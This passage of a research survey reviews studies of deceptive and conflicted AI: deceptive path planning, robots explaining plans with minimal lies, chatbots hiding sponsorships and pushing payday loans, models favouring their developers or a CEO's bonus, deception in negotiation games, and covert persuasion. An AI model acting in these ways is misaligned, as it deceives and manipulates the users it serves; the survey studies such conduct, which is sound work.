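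In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested deceptive planners against an observer that learns. The observer, a neural network, received roughly the first half of each route across a grid and predicted which of five destinations the agent would reach. It was then trained on the full route and the true destination. Over 400 trips, planners with fixed methods became steadily easier to predict. An agent that adjusted its routes after every trip also became easier to predict, because each adjustment responded to an observer that had since improved.

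Cao and colleagues' own method makes the same adjustments, but after every two trips it also revises the policy they start from, choosing one that should still work after the observer's next updates. This method kept the observer's probability for the true destination lowest, but its routes were slightly longer. In a further test, pirates chased the agent by heading for the predicted destination. They caught it more often as the observer gained experience, though the increase was slowest with the new method. After every trip, the agent also learned the exact probability the observer had given to each destination, which is an unusual advantage because a real thief would be unlikely to disclose it.

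### Explaining a plan that looks wrong

Even an observer who shares the agent's goal can misread its plan if their mental model of the agent is wrong. In Kambhampati (2019), *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, a rescue robot finds debris on the route its human commander expects it to take. It can clear the debris and go that way, which is *explicable* behaviour, or take a better route and explain why.

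In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) worked out how a planner could find such explanations. They treat the robot's and the human's models of the task as two lists of statements. *Model reconciliation* corrects the human's list until the robot's plan makes sense, meaning that it is optimal according to the corrected list.

In one example, a robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The human knows none of this, so when the robot picks up a block, tucks its arm and moves, the tucking looks pointless. Telling the human only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

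This explanation can stop working later. If the human learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate action to lower it, because they still don't know that tucking lowers it too. For the explanation to remain valid whatever else the human learns, the robot needs to explain both that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the human's model. In block-stacking and rover problems, where the two models differed in ten places, one to three corrections were enough. In logistics problems with five differences, four or five were necessary. Finding the shortest explanation took much longer as the differences increased. In one problem, the time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten. The method assumes that the robot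 knows the human's model exactly and that the human can work out the best plan as well as the robot can.

### The constraint that keeps explanations honest

While searching for an explanation, the planner can change the human's model only by adding a statement that is in the robot's own model or removing one that isn't. So every correction must be true as far as the robot knows. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this constraint, the planner could deceive people.

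*(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, illustrates this choice with a robot in a damaged building. A human asks the robot for a photo of the swimming pool. The blueprint shows a door leading straight to the pool area, so the human wonders why the robot plans a long detour. The door is clear, but rubble blocks the way in two other places.

| What the robot tells the human | True in the robot's model? | Corrections |
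|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks these two places | Yes | 2 |
| There is no door to the pool area | No | 1 |
| Rubble blocks the door | No | 1 |

All three explanations make the detour look like the best plan, and the two lies are shorter. A planner that looks for the shortest explanation will therefore choose a lie if it is allowed to, even if it shares the human's goal. The constraint guarantees that the robot is sincere, but the robot will still pass on an error if a faulty sensor reports rubble that isn't there.

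Lies are harder to compute because the planner has more possible models to search. If the two models differ in d places, a truthful planner has at most 2^d corrected models to consider, or 1,024 when d is 10. A planner that can add or delete any statement in either model has far more, and one that can also invent things has no fixed limit. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply believable inventions, which would make the search easier.

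The robot's plan need not even be good. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that if the planner ignores its own model, it can search for changes to the human's beliefs that make any plan look best to them. When its goals conflict with the human's, the planner can use this method to justify any self-serving choice. A garage's AI, for instance, could look for the smallest set of false beliefs that would make an unnecessary repair seem sensible.

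A planner can also mislead without explaining anything. If the robot's real goal is to sit by the pool, it can climb over the rubble along the route the human expects. The human sees nothing odd and keeps believing the robot is only there to take a photo.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that designers would have to program these lies deliberately. That is true of a planner with hand-written rules, but chatbots trained on user feedback have learned to deceive without anyone programming them to.

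### Lies, omissions and after-the-fact rationales

Denying that the door exists is deception in the ordinary sense, just like inventing rubble at the door, because the robot asserts something it believes is false. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the denial a "lie of omission", though, because it removes something from the human's model.

Even with the constraint in place, the robot still withholds some information, because a short explanation corrects only the mistakes that make the plan look wrong. In the pool example, a collapsed wall seems to open another route. The robot's first explanation doesn't mention that this route is also blocked, so when the human notices the gap, they ask again why the robot didn't go that way. Such omissions save a friendly listener time, but people may base later decisions on the mistakes that remain. A planner with conflicting goals could choose, among equally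 short true explanations, the one that leaves uncorrected the mistakes most useful to the planner.

An after-the-fact rationale is a true statement that supports the plan but played no part in choosing it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, give the example of a rescuer who explains a detour by saying that the left and right parts of the building aren't connected in the upper area. This is true, but the rescuer planned the route step by step and never considered the missing connection. Most of the people they surveyed didn't object to such explanations, although Sreedharan and colleagues note that one could call them lies.

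Whether a rationale deceives depends on what the listener asked. If they want to know whether the detour is sensible, a true reason answers the question, even if the planner found it after choosing the route. If they want to know why the robot chose the detour, a reason found afterward gives them a false belief about how the robot decides. The constraint can't prevent this because it covers only statements about the task, not about the planner's reasoning. To tell whether the stated reason led to the choice, someone would need a record of how the robot made the plan.

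## What do language models do when someone else's interests conflict with the user's?

A deployed language model serves several parties. The *user* asks it for advice. The *operator* is the business that builds a product on the model, such as a travel website. Operators usually give the model instructions in a *system prompt* that the user can't see. The *developer* is the company that trained the model. A *conflict of interest* arises when the model has a reason to serve someone other than the user. An operator can create one with a single line in the system prompt, and a developer can create one through training, on purpose or by accident. The user usually doesn't know what the operator or developer did, so these cases involve private information as well as conflicting goals.

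An AI adviser can omit a fact or make a false statement, as in the used-car example, or it can make a *biased recommendation*. If a manufacturer pays a dealer to favour its cars, the AI on the dealer's website might recommend one of them when a cheaper car would suit the buyer just as well. A model can do any of these three things without the others.

### Recommending a sponsored flight

The cheap-talk benchmark gave models a numerical bias, while Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used ordinary business instructions to create conflicts of interest. They sorted these conflicts into seven types, drawing on Grice's maxims and advertising regulation. A model might recommend a more expensive sponsored product, bring up one the user didn't ask about, praise it too highly, hide its price, hide the sponsorship, promote a service the user doesn't need, or promote one that would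 harm them. The study covered 23 models from seven developers, the newest from late 2025.

In the first experiment, each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site. One version of the system prompt told it to prioritise flights from three sponsoring airlines. A customer needed to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to choose between two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. This experiment measured only biased recommendations.

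On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to customers who seemed well off, such as a neurosurgeon, and 48.6% of the time to customers who seemed poorer, such as a fast-food worker. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time overall. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro (0%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) recommended it to poorer customers less than 30% of the time. Reasoning before answering widened the gap between the two groups, lowering the rate by 9.0 percentage points for poorer customers and raising it by 17.5 for richer ones.

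Wu and colleagues then gave the models the customer's wealth, w, and the site's commission rate, r, to see which mattered more. They assumed that

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (p₀ − p₁)/w + γ × r × p₁,

where p₁ is the price of the sponsored flight and p₀ the price of the other. The term α captures a model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β the weight it gives to the customer's money, and γ the weight it gives to the company's commission. Before fitting the weights, they put the two terms on a common scale. Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the figures were 0.81 and 0.35. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, while their response to the commission was less consistent. They seem to have followed the instruction to favour sponsors, and moderated it according to what the customer could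 afford, without paying much attention to how much the site would earn.

That moderation had limits. When the customer couldn't afford either flight, models still recommended the more expensive one 31.5% of the time on average.

When the operator told models to act only in the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

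### Leaving out the sponsorship

In the second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to judge what the models then told the customer. The table shows results for four of the newest models, all of which reasoned before answering. The two ends of each range are the results for the two types of customer.

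| Model | Praised the sponsored flight more | Left out its price | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–43% | 0–1% | 81–84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Promoting the sponsored flight and hiding the sponsorship did not always go together. Claude Opus 4.5 never promoted the sponsored flight over the customer's choice, but it never said that the airline was a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always promoted it, and was the most open of the four about the sponsorship. Across all the models, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship and 21% left out the price. The models that hid prices were mostly older or weaker.

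Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers from any model. Praise is harder to classify, but the researchers assigned sponsors at random, so an impartial adviser would describe the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time, and less often given its price. Grok's praise was therefore unjustified on average, even though each factual detail was correct.

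Earlier work gave more reason to worry about false statements. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, had models act as tour guides for a tourist picking mushrooms, in a game like the one in which Sumers and colleagues' speakers exaggerated to help their listeners. Liu and colleagues described each model's choices with the formula

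utility = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty,

where honesty is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and helpfulness is the tourist's expected reward. Training on human feedback made two models both more honest and more helpful. Step-by-step reasoning raised λ, and most of the models then told more falsehoods, usually helpful ones. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models tested, told none when they could choose freely among the claims.

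The tour guide had no conflict of interest, because its falsehoods benefited the tourist. The newer models in the flight experiment had a reason to act against the customer, and they did so through what they recommended and what they left out.

### Unneeded services and payday loans

For the last two conflicts, the system prompt told ten models to promote certain sponsors when they believed it was necessary for the user's benefit. One user asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services. Every model solved the problem, so none withheld help to send customers to a sponsor. But Claude Opus 4.5 also mentioned a sponsor in 25% of its replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did.

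Another user was short of money for something like rent or a relative's insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted the lenders in at most 1% of its replies, while the other nine models did so in more than 60%. The instruction gave the models a reason not to promote a product that would harm the user, so obedience alone doesn't explain the high rates.

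Wu and colleagues created every conflict with a prompt and used price as the main difference between products. They didn't test models that developers had trained to sell, or agents with search tools and memory. Their experiment also doesn't cover every form of chatbot advertising. *LLMAdBench* (2026) discusses a design that leaves the model's answer unchanged and adds an advertisement separately, and associates it with OpenAI and Perplexity. If the model that writes the answer is never told who the sponsors are, an advertisement can't bias the answer in this way.

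### Asking for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the four tests in May 2026 on ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and on two of the original 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They had to correct three errors in their own program. At first, the model that judged the replies ran out of space before giving a verdict, so the sponsored-recommendation rate came out at 4.7%. The program also discarded some answers stored in an unexpected place. Finally, the judge had access to the tested model's reasoning and wrongly counted the word "sponsoring" there as a disclosure to the customer.

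After these corrections, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to richer customers. The exact rates are uncertain, because three judges rated the same replies and got averages of 47%, 65% and 71%. The judges agreed much more closely on the study's main addition, a test of what happened when the customer added a short request to their message.

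| Customer's added request | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request is about thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). It almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, although one small model still made them 8% of the time. Asking for a table may not be the main reason, despite the study's title, because the request also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well by itself. Maier and colleagues didn't test a request for a table alone.

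The request works by replacing the operator's criterion with the customer's. A customer who cares about several things besides price would need to state them. The model was also shown both flights. If an operator removed the cheaper flight from the list, the customer could not recover it by asking the model.

Maier and colleagues emphasise one exception, payday loans. Both OpenAI models promoted them in all 100 of their replies, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8%. A program counted any reply that named a lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted warnings against these loans. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the rate by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish such a low figure. They argue that people in financial distress can't shop around, so safety training has to solve this problem because customers'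 requests can't. They never tried the added requests on the loan questions, so this claim is untested.

### Does it help to disclose the sponsorship?

A user who knows about a sponsor could discount the model's advice, as a pragmatic listener would. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people do this. Across two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, and the rest talked to one of five leading models.

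Of the participants who used the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The rate was similar, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the system prompt told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the rate rose to 61.2%. Adding a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels did not lower the rate by a statistically significant amount (55.5%). When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and participants were even worse at identifying which books it had promoted.

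These participants were not necessarily worse off, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. People kept their book instead of taking a dollar about equally often in every group. Salvi and colleagues measured the effect of biased recommendations, and their instructions to persuade were stronger than those in the flight experiment. Their results suggest that failing to disclose sponsorship is only part of the problem, since the recommendations still worked when it was disclosed.

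### Loyalty to a boss

A conflict can also arise when nobody tells the model to favour anyone. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to pass this target, and in the other half it was $30,000 short, so cutting the spending would secure the bonus. Each system prompt told the model to be objective and said it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor.

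Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was short of the target. Because a shortfall may be a legitimate reason to save money, So and Imas compared this with the 4.3-point increase for models that reported to the auditor. The difference of 3.8 points is their estimate of loyalty. It narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.065, one-sided), but is significant when the comparison group combines models that reported to the board with those that reported to the auditor. The shortfall had no detectable effect on an equipment purchase that wouldn't affect the bonus.

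A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The shortfall increased the recommended cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it went to the other executive.

Here, the person receiving the advice gains and the company that deploys the model loses. So and Imas measured biased recommendations and examined the reasons the models gave, but didn't test for false statements. Models often mentioned the bonus openly, as though it were a sound business reason, without calling it a conflict of interest. In one example, a model calculated the effect on the bonus in its reasoning and concluded that it shouldn't drive the decision, but its explanation to the chief executive didn't mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that short explanations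 naturally omit things, so this doesn't prove deliberate concealment.

The best remedy tested was to state in the system prompt that the bonus was a conflict that must not influence the advice. In the four models that allowed a comparison, this reduced the effect of the shortfall from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general instruction to identify conflicts had a smaller and less certain effect.

The results cover only one kind of business decision and include no human advisers for comparison. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026. After pilot tests, So and Imas selected the models to include both responsive and unresponsive ones. Five of the eight cut significantly more when the chief executive's bonus was at stake, while OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't.

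A general instruction to pursue profit can have a similar effect. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), such an instruction made eight reasoning models 6.8 points more likely to dismiss ambiguous signs of a safety problem. The models acknowledged the risks in their reasoning and then explained them away. The effect ranged from zero in some models to more than 20 points in others.

### Loyalty to the developer

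Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for partiality that no operator had requested. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models 25 questions about them, including whether a story was accurate, what it left out, and whether the user should boycott the company. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on tone, stance and completeness, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

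Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourably a company's models discussed stories about that company, after adjusting for how favourable each model was overall and how bad each story was. On their measure, 0 means no partiality and 1 means the most favourable answers possible about the model's own developer and the least favourable about everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. On the five-point scale, these scores range from about 0.6 of a point for xAI to 0.14 for OpenAI. The study found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

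No single conversation would reveal a bias this small, but very many people get answers from the same few models. Because the score combines tone, stance and completeness, it can't show whether the models omitted facts or only interpreted them more kindly. The study didn't count false statements separately. Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies.

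Only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, sometimes disclosed who had made them and told the user to take that into account. Because it had a conflict of interest, Opus 4.7 once declined to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic.

At each of the four affected companies, the newest and most capable model was the least partial or tied for least partial. Newer models may be fairer, but Finke and Casper note that they may also be better at recognising tests. Most of the differences between models from the same company were within the margin of error, and the sample included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

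The experiment can't show where the partiality comes from. A developer might have trained the model to be partial deliberately, or caused it by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also suggest that a model might protect its developer's reputation to further its own goals. Or the model may simply have acquired a good opinion of its developer. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), every model tested pulled users who disagreed with it towards its own opinions, usually without saying so, even though no third party stood to gain.

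## What happens when people bargain with, compete against or are persuaded by an AI?

Most of the experiments on conflicts of interest recorded what models wrote, but the harm also depends on how people respond, since they can refuse a deal, break a promise or argue back. In several experiments from 2026, people faced an AI that was trying to score points, close a deal or change their minds. The simplest was a game in which both sides knew all the payoffs, so the difficulty came from conflicting goals rather than private information about the world.

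### A repeated game against GPT-5.2

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 30 | 0 |
| Player defects | 37 | 17 |

Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the partner does, so players who meet for only one round have no reason to cooperate. In this experiment, each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. On average, always cooperating earns 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points, while always defecting earns 37 + 0.8 × 17/(1 − 0.8) = 105. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither player gains by cooperating alone.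 Cheap talk can help the players settle on cooperation, even though it doesn't change the payoffs.

Of the 234 participants, 180 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI, and the other 54 played against one another. Each participant played seven games.

| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
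| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

A single chat accounted for nearly all of the increase in cooperation. In earlier experiments, people cooperated less with machines than with other people, but these participants cooperated at least as much with the AI as human pairs did with each other. Their lead over the human pairs was borderline significant and shrank to 3 percentage points in the last three games. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether talking increases cooperation more with an AI than with a person.

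When cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first (in 99.6% of cases without chat). GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating, but without chat it responded to nearly every defection by defecting, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the game ended. People punished defections less often and more briefly. Some punishment is necessary to make cooperation worthwhile, but GPT-5.2 may have punished too much, since each player earns 13 fewer points in a round of mutual defection than in one of mutual cooperation.

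Players' messages were a good guide to their actions, unlike in Lafky and colleagues' one-off games. When players promised to cooperate if their partner did, they kept the promise in 94% to 98% of cases, probably because cooperation was in their own interest. They carried out threats to punish a defection only half the time. These figures combine human and AI speakers, so we can't tell from them which was bluffing.

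Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. With chat before every round, 40% of those facing the AI seemed to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15% of those facing a person. A partner could exploit that strategy by defecting every time. But the estimate is weak, because people who would punish a defection can't be distinguished from unconditional cooperators until a defection happens, and fewer than one in six rounds against the chatting AI followed a defection. All these results also come from one model with one set of instructions.

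### Deals that nobody has to keep

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added private information to conflicting goals. Its game resembles the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. They can make deals in private chats, but the rules don't enforce these deals.

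Forty people from one university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents drawn from six Google, OpenAI and xAI models. O'Neill and colleagues then ran games from the same starting positions with an AI in the human's place.

| | People | Average AI agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Deals closed without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
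| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

In the study, humans were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance could easily explain the gap between humans and the average AI agent (p = 0.43), although the abstract describes humans as significantly less reliable than AI agents.

An agent can also keep its agreements and still be dishonest, for example by respecting a truce while lying about which regions it wants. Gemini 3.1 Pro's private reasoning indicated that it had sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average agent. O'Neill and colleagues had no record of the human players' thoughts, so they couldn't calculate a deception rate for them.

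AI agents won more games against other AIs when they were told to deceive if necessary. Their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, and the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%. But telling them instead to demand better terms raised the win rate almost as much, to 30.9%.

Unlike the students who overcommunicated in cheap-talk games, the human players in this game were guarded, and the AI agents were less so. The humans made simple deals and almost never promised troops.

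### Does it help to know what the other side wants?

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities should be able to give way on whatever it values least and ask for something better in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two AI agents bargaining over a car. No people took part. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and had to agree on ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery time.

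Each agent had its own private weights for these terms. In some trials, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A score of 0 means an agent did no better than by walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal contract. Each row of the table covers 100 trials.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
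| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller, even though an informed seller could in principle look for the contract that suits it best among those the buyer would just accept. The buyer's gain may not be real, because the averages behind it may leave out failed negotiations, as they do in the study's second experiment. If so, and we count each failure as zero, the buyer's average is about 0.56 whether or not the seller is informed, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when it is informed.

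The agents' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers tended to treat those priorities as a guide to what to concede, and asked for little in return. When the buyer and seller wanted different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price for it.

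The final price depended much more on the first price either agent mentioned than on how much the agents cared about price. Making both agents write down before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't make deals more efficient.

The same model also played the buyer and tended to hold back what it thought the seller wanted, which counts against one possible explanation, that developers train models to be helpful. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, DeepSeek-R1, but only for car sales. Their result suggests that an accurate mental model is of little use to a negotiator that doesn't plan around it.

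### When people can see the AI's reasoning

A company could instead show the AI's thinking to the person on the other side. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* with OpenAI's GPT-4o, first in 2,000 conversations with simulated people and then with 290 real people.

In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had private information and a reason to hide it. For example, a sales agent could gain by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable, and a health organisation's representative had a motive to play down travel restrictions.

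Cohen and colleagues varied five attributes of the AI: its warmth, expertise, adaptability, ability to infer what the person was thinking, and *transparency*, which meant occasionally showing the person its reasoning. In the simulations, they also varied how extraverted and agreeable the person was.

In simulated job negotiations, the candidate's personality had the strongest effects. Agreeable candidates, for example, scored fewer points. In the experiment with real people, the AI's attributes, especially its transparency, mattered more than personality. However, only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, so the experiment was unlikely to detect that trait's effects.

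Transparency was associated with higher scores in the low-stakes job negotiation and lower scores in the high-stakes one. The scoring may explain the difference. In the high-stakes version, every point one side gained was a point the other lost. In the low-stakes version, the start date mattered less to the candidate than to the manager. Moving it from June to August gave the manager 2,400 points and took only 800 from the candidate. If the manager then added $5,000 to the salary, 1,500 points went back to the candidate, leaving the manager 900 points better off and the candidate 700. Seeing the AI's priorities can help someone find such a swap, but the high-stakes version had none.

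In both versions, people who could see the AI's reasoning rated it as less truthful and felt they had achieved less. The sales scenario produced a stranger result. With real customers, a language model that read the transcripts judged the transparent AI to be more truthful, while the customers judged it to be less so. (With simulated customers, transparency had lowered the language model's rating.)

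The customers may have been right to be wary, because the AI's goal was to make a sale. But if showing an AI's reasoning makes the AI more honest but less trusted, a company has little commercial reason to do so.

These findings are tentative. Each combination of scenario and AI settings had only about a dozen participants, and the method estimated the relative strength of effects without testing them for statistical significance. GPT-4o is also an old model.

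### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

People can also bring their own AI to a negotiation. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), the AI helped one player bargain with two others whose interests conflicted with that player's. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player's values for the chips were private. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and either of the others could accept.

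Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player. Players could ignore the help on any turn, but they couldn't veto a move the delegate made. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trade.

| Help available | Change in the group's gain | Players who would choose it again |
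|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The remaining 21% preferred no help. The most popular kind of help brought no measurable benefit, and the delegate, the only kind that seemed to work, was much less popular. The delegate's benefit is uncertain. It was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The measured benefit also implies a total of about 0.62, higher than the 0.595 that groups of only AI agents achieved in simulations. Since people still made many of the moves in the delegate games, the true benefit is probably smaller.

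Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". People tend to favour cautious, fair-looking trades, such as one chip for one chip, and they often changed or ignored the AI's better suggestions. In games with an adviser, trades that began with AI help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for the rest.

But time pressure may also have favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. This left players less time to read an adviser's suggestion or revise a plan after a coach's comments, whereas the delegate acted for them.

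### Out-arguing experts

In a persuasion experiment, the AI tries to move someone towards an assigned position, whether or not that position is right. The AI can also draw on far more facts than the listener can check during the conversation, so it has private information as well as a conflicting goal.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The table shows how many points human persuaders shifted people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points the AI shifted them.

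| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI conditions used six models from four companies, so the result doesn't depend on a single system, though some models are more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

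The debaters improved only slightly after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

Speed let the AI make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was limited. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

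People trust too readily when they are persuaded by the number of claims. A fast writer assigned a position can produce dozens of supporting claims whether or not the position is right, so a pragmatic listener would learn little from their number. The experiments don't establish why more claims persuade people, though. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing.

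The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people reported more trust in AI after it had promoted the theory than after it had debunked it. A later correction reversed the harm. Instructing the model to give only accurate information protected people better than their own scepticism did, making the model far less effective at promoting the theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

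People may also resist an AI less because they see no point in arguing with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion.

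### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and after people had used it for four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

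For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

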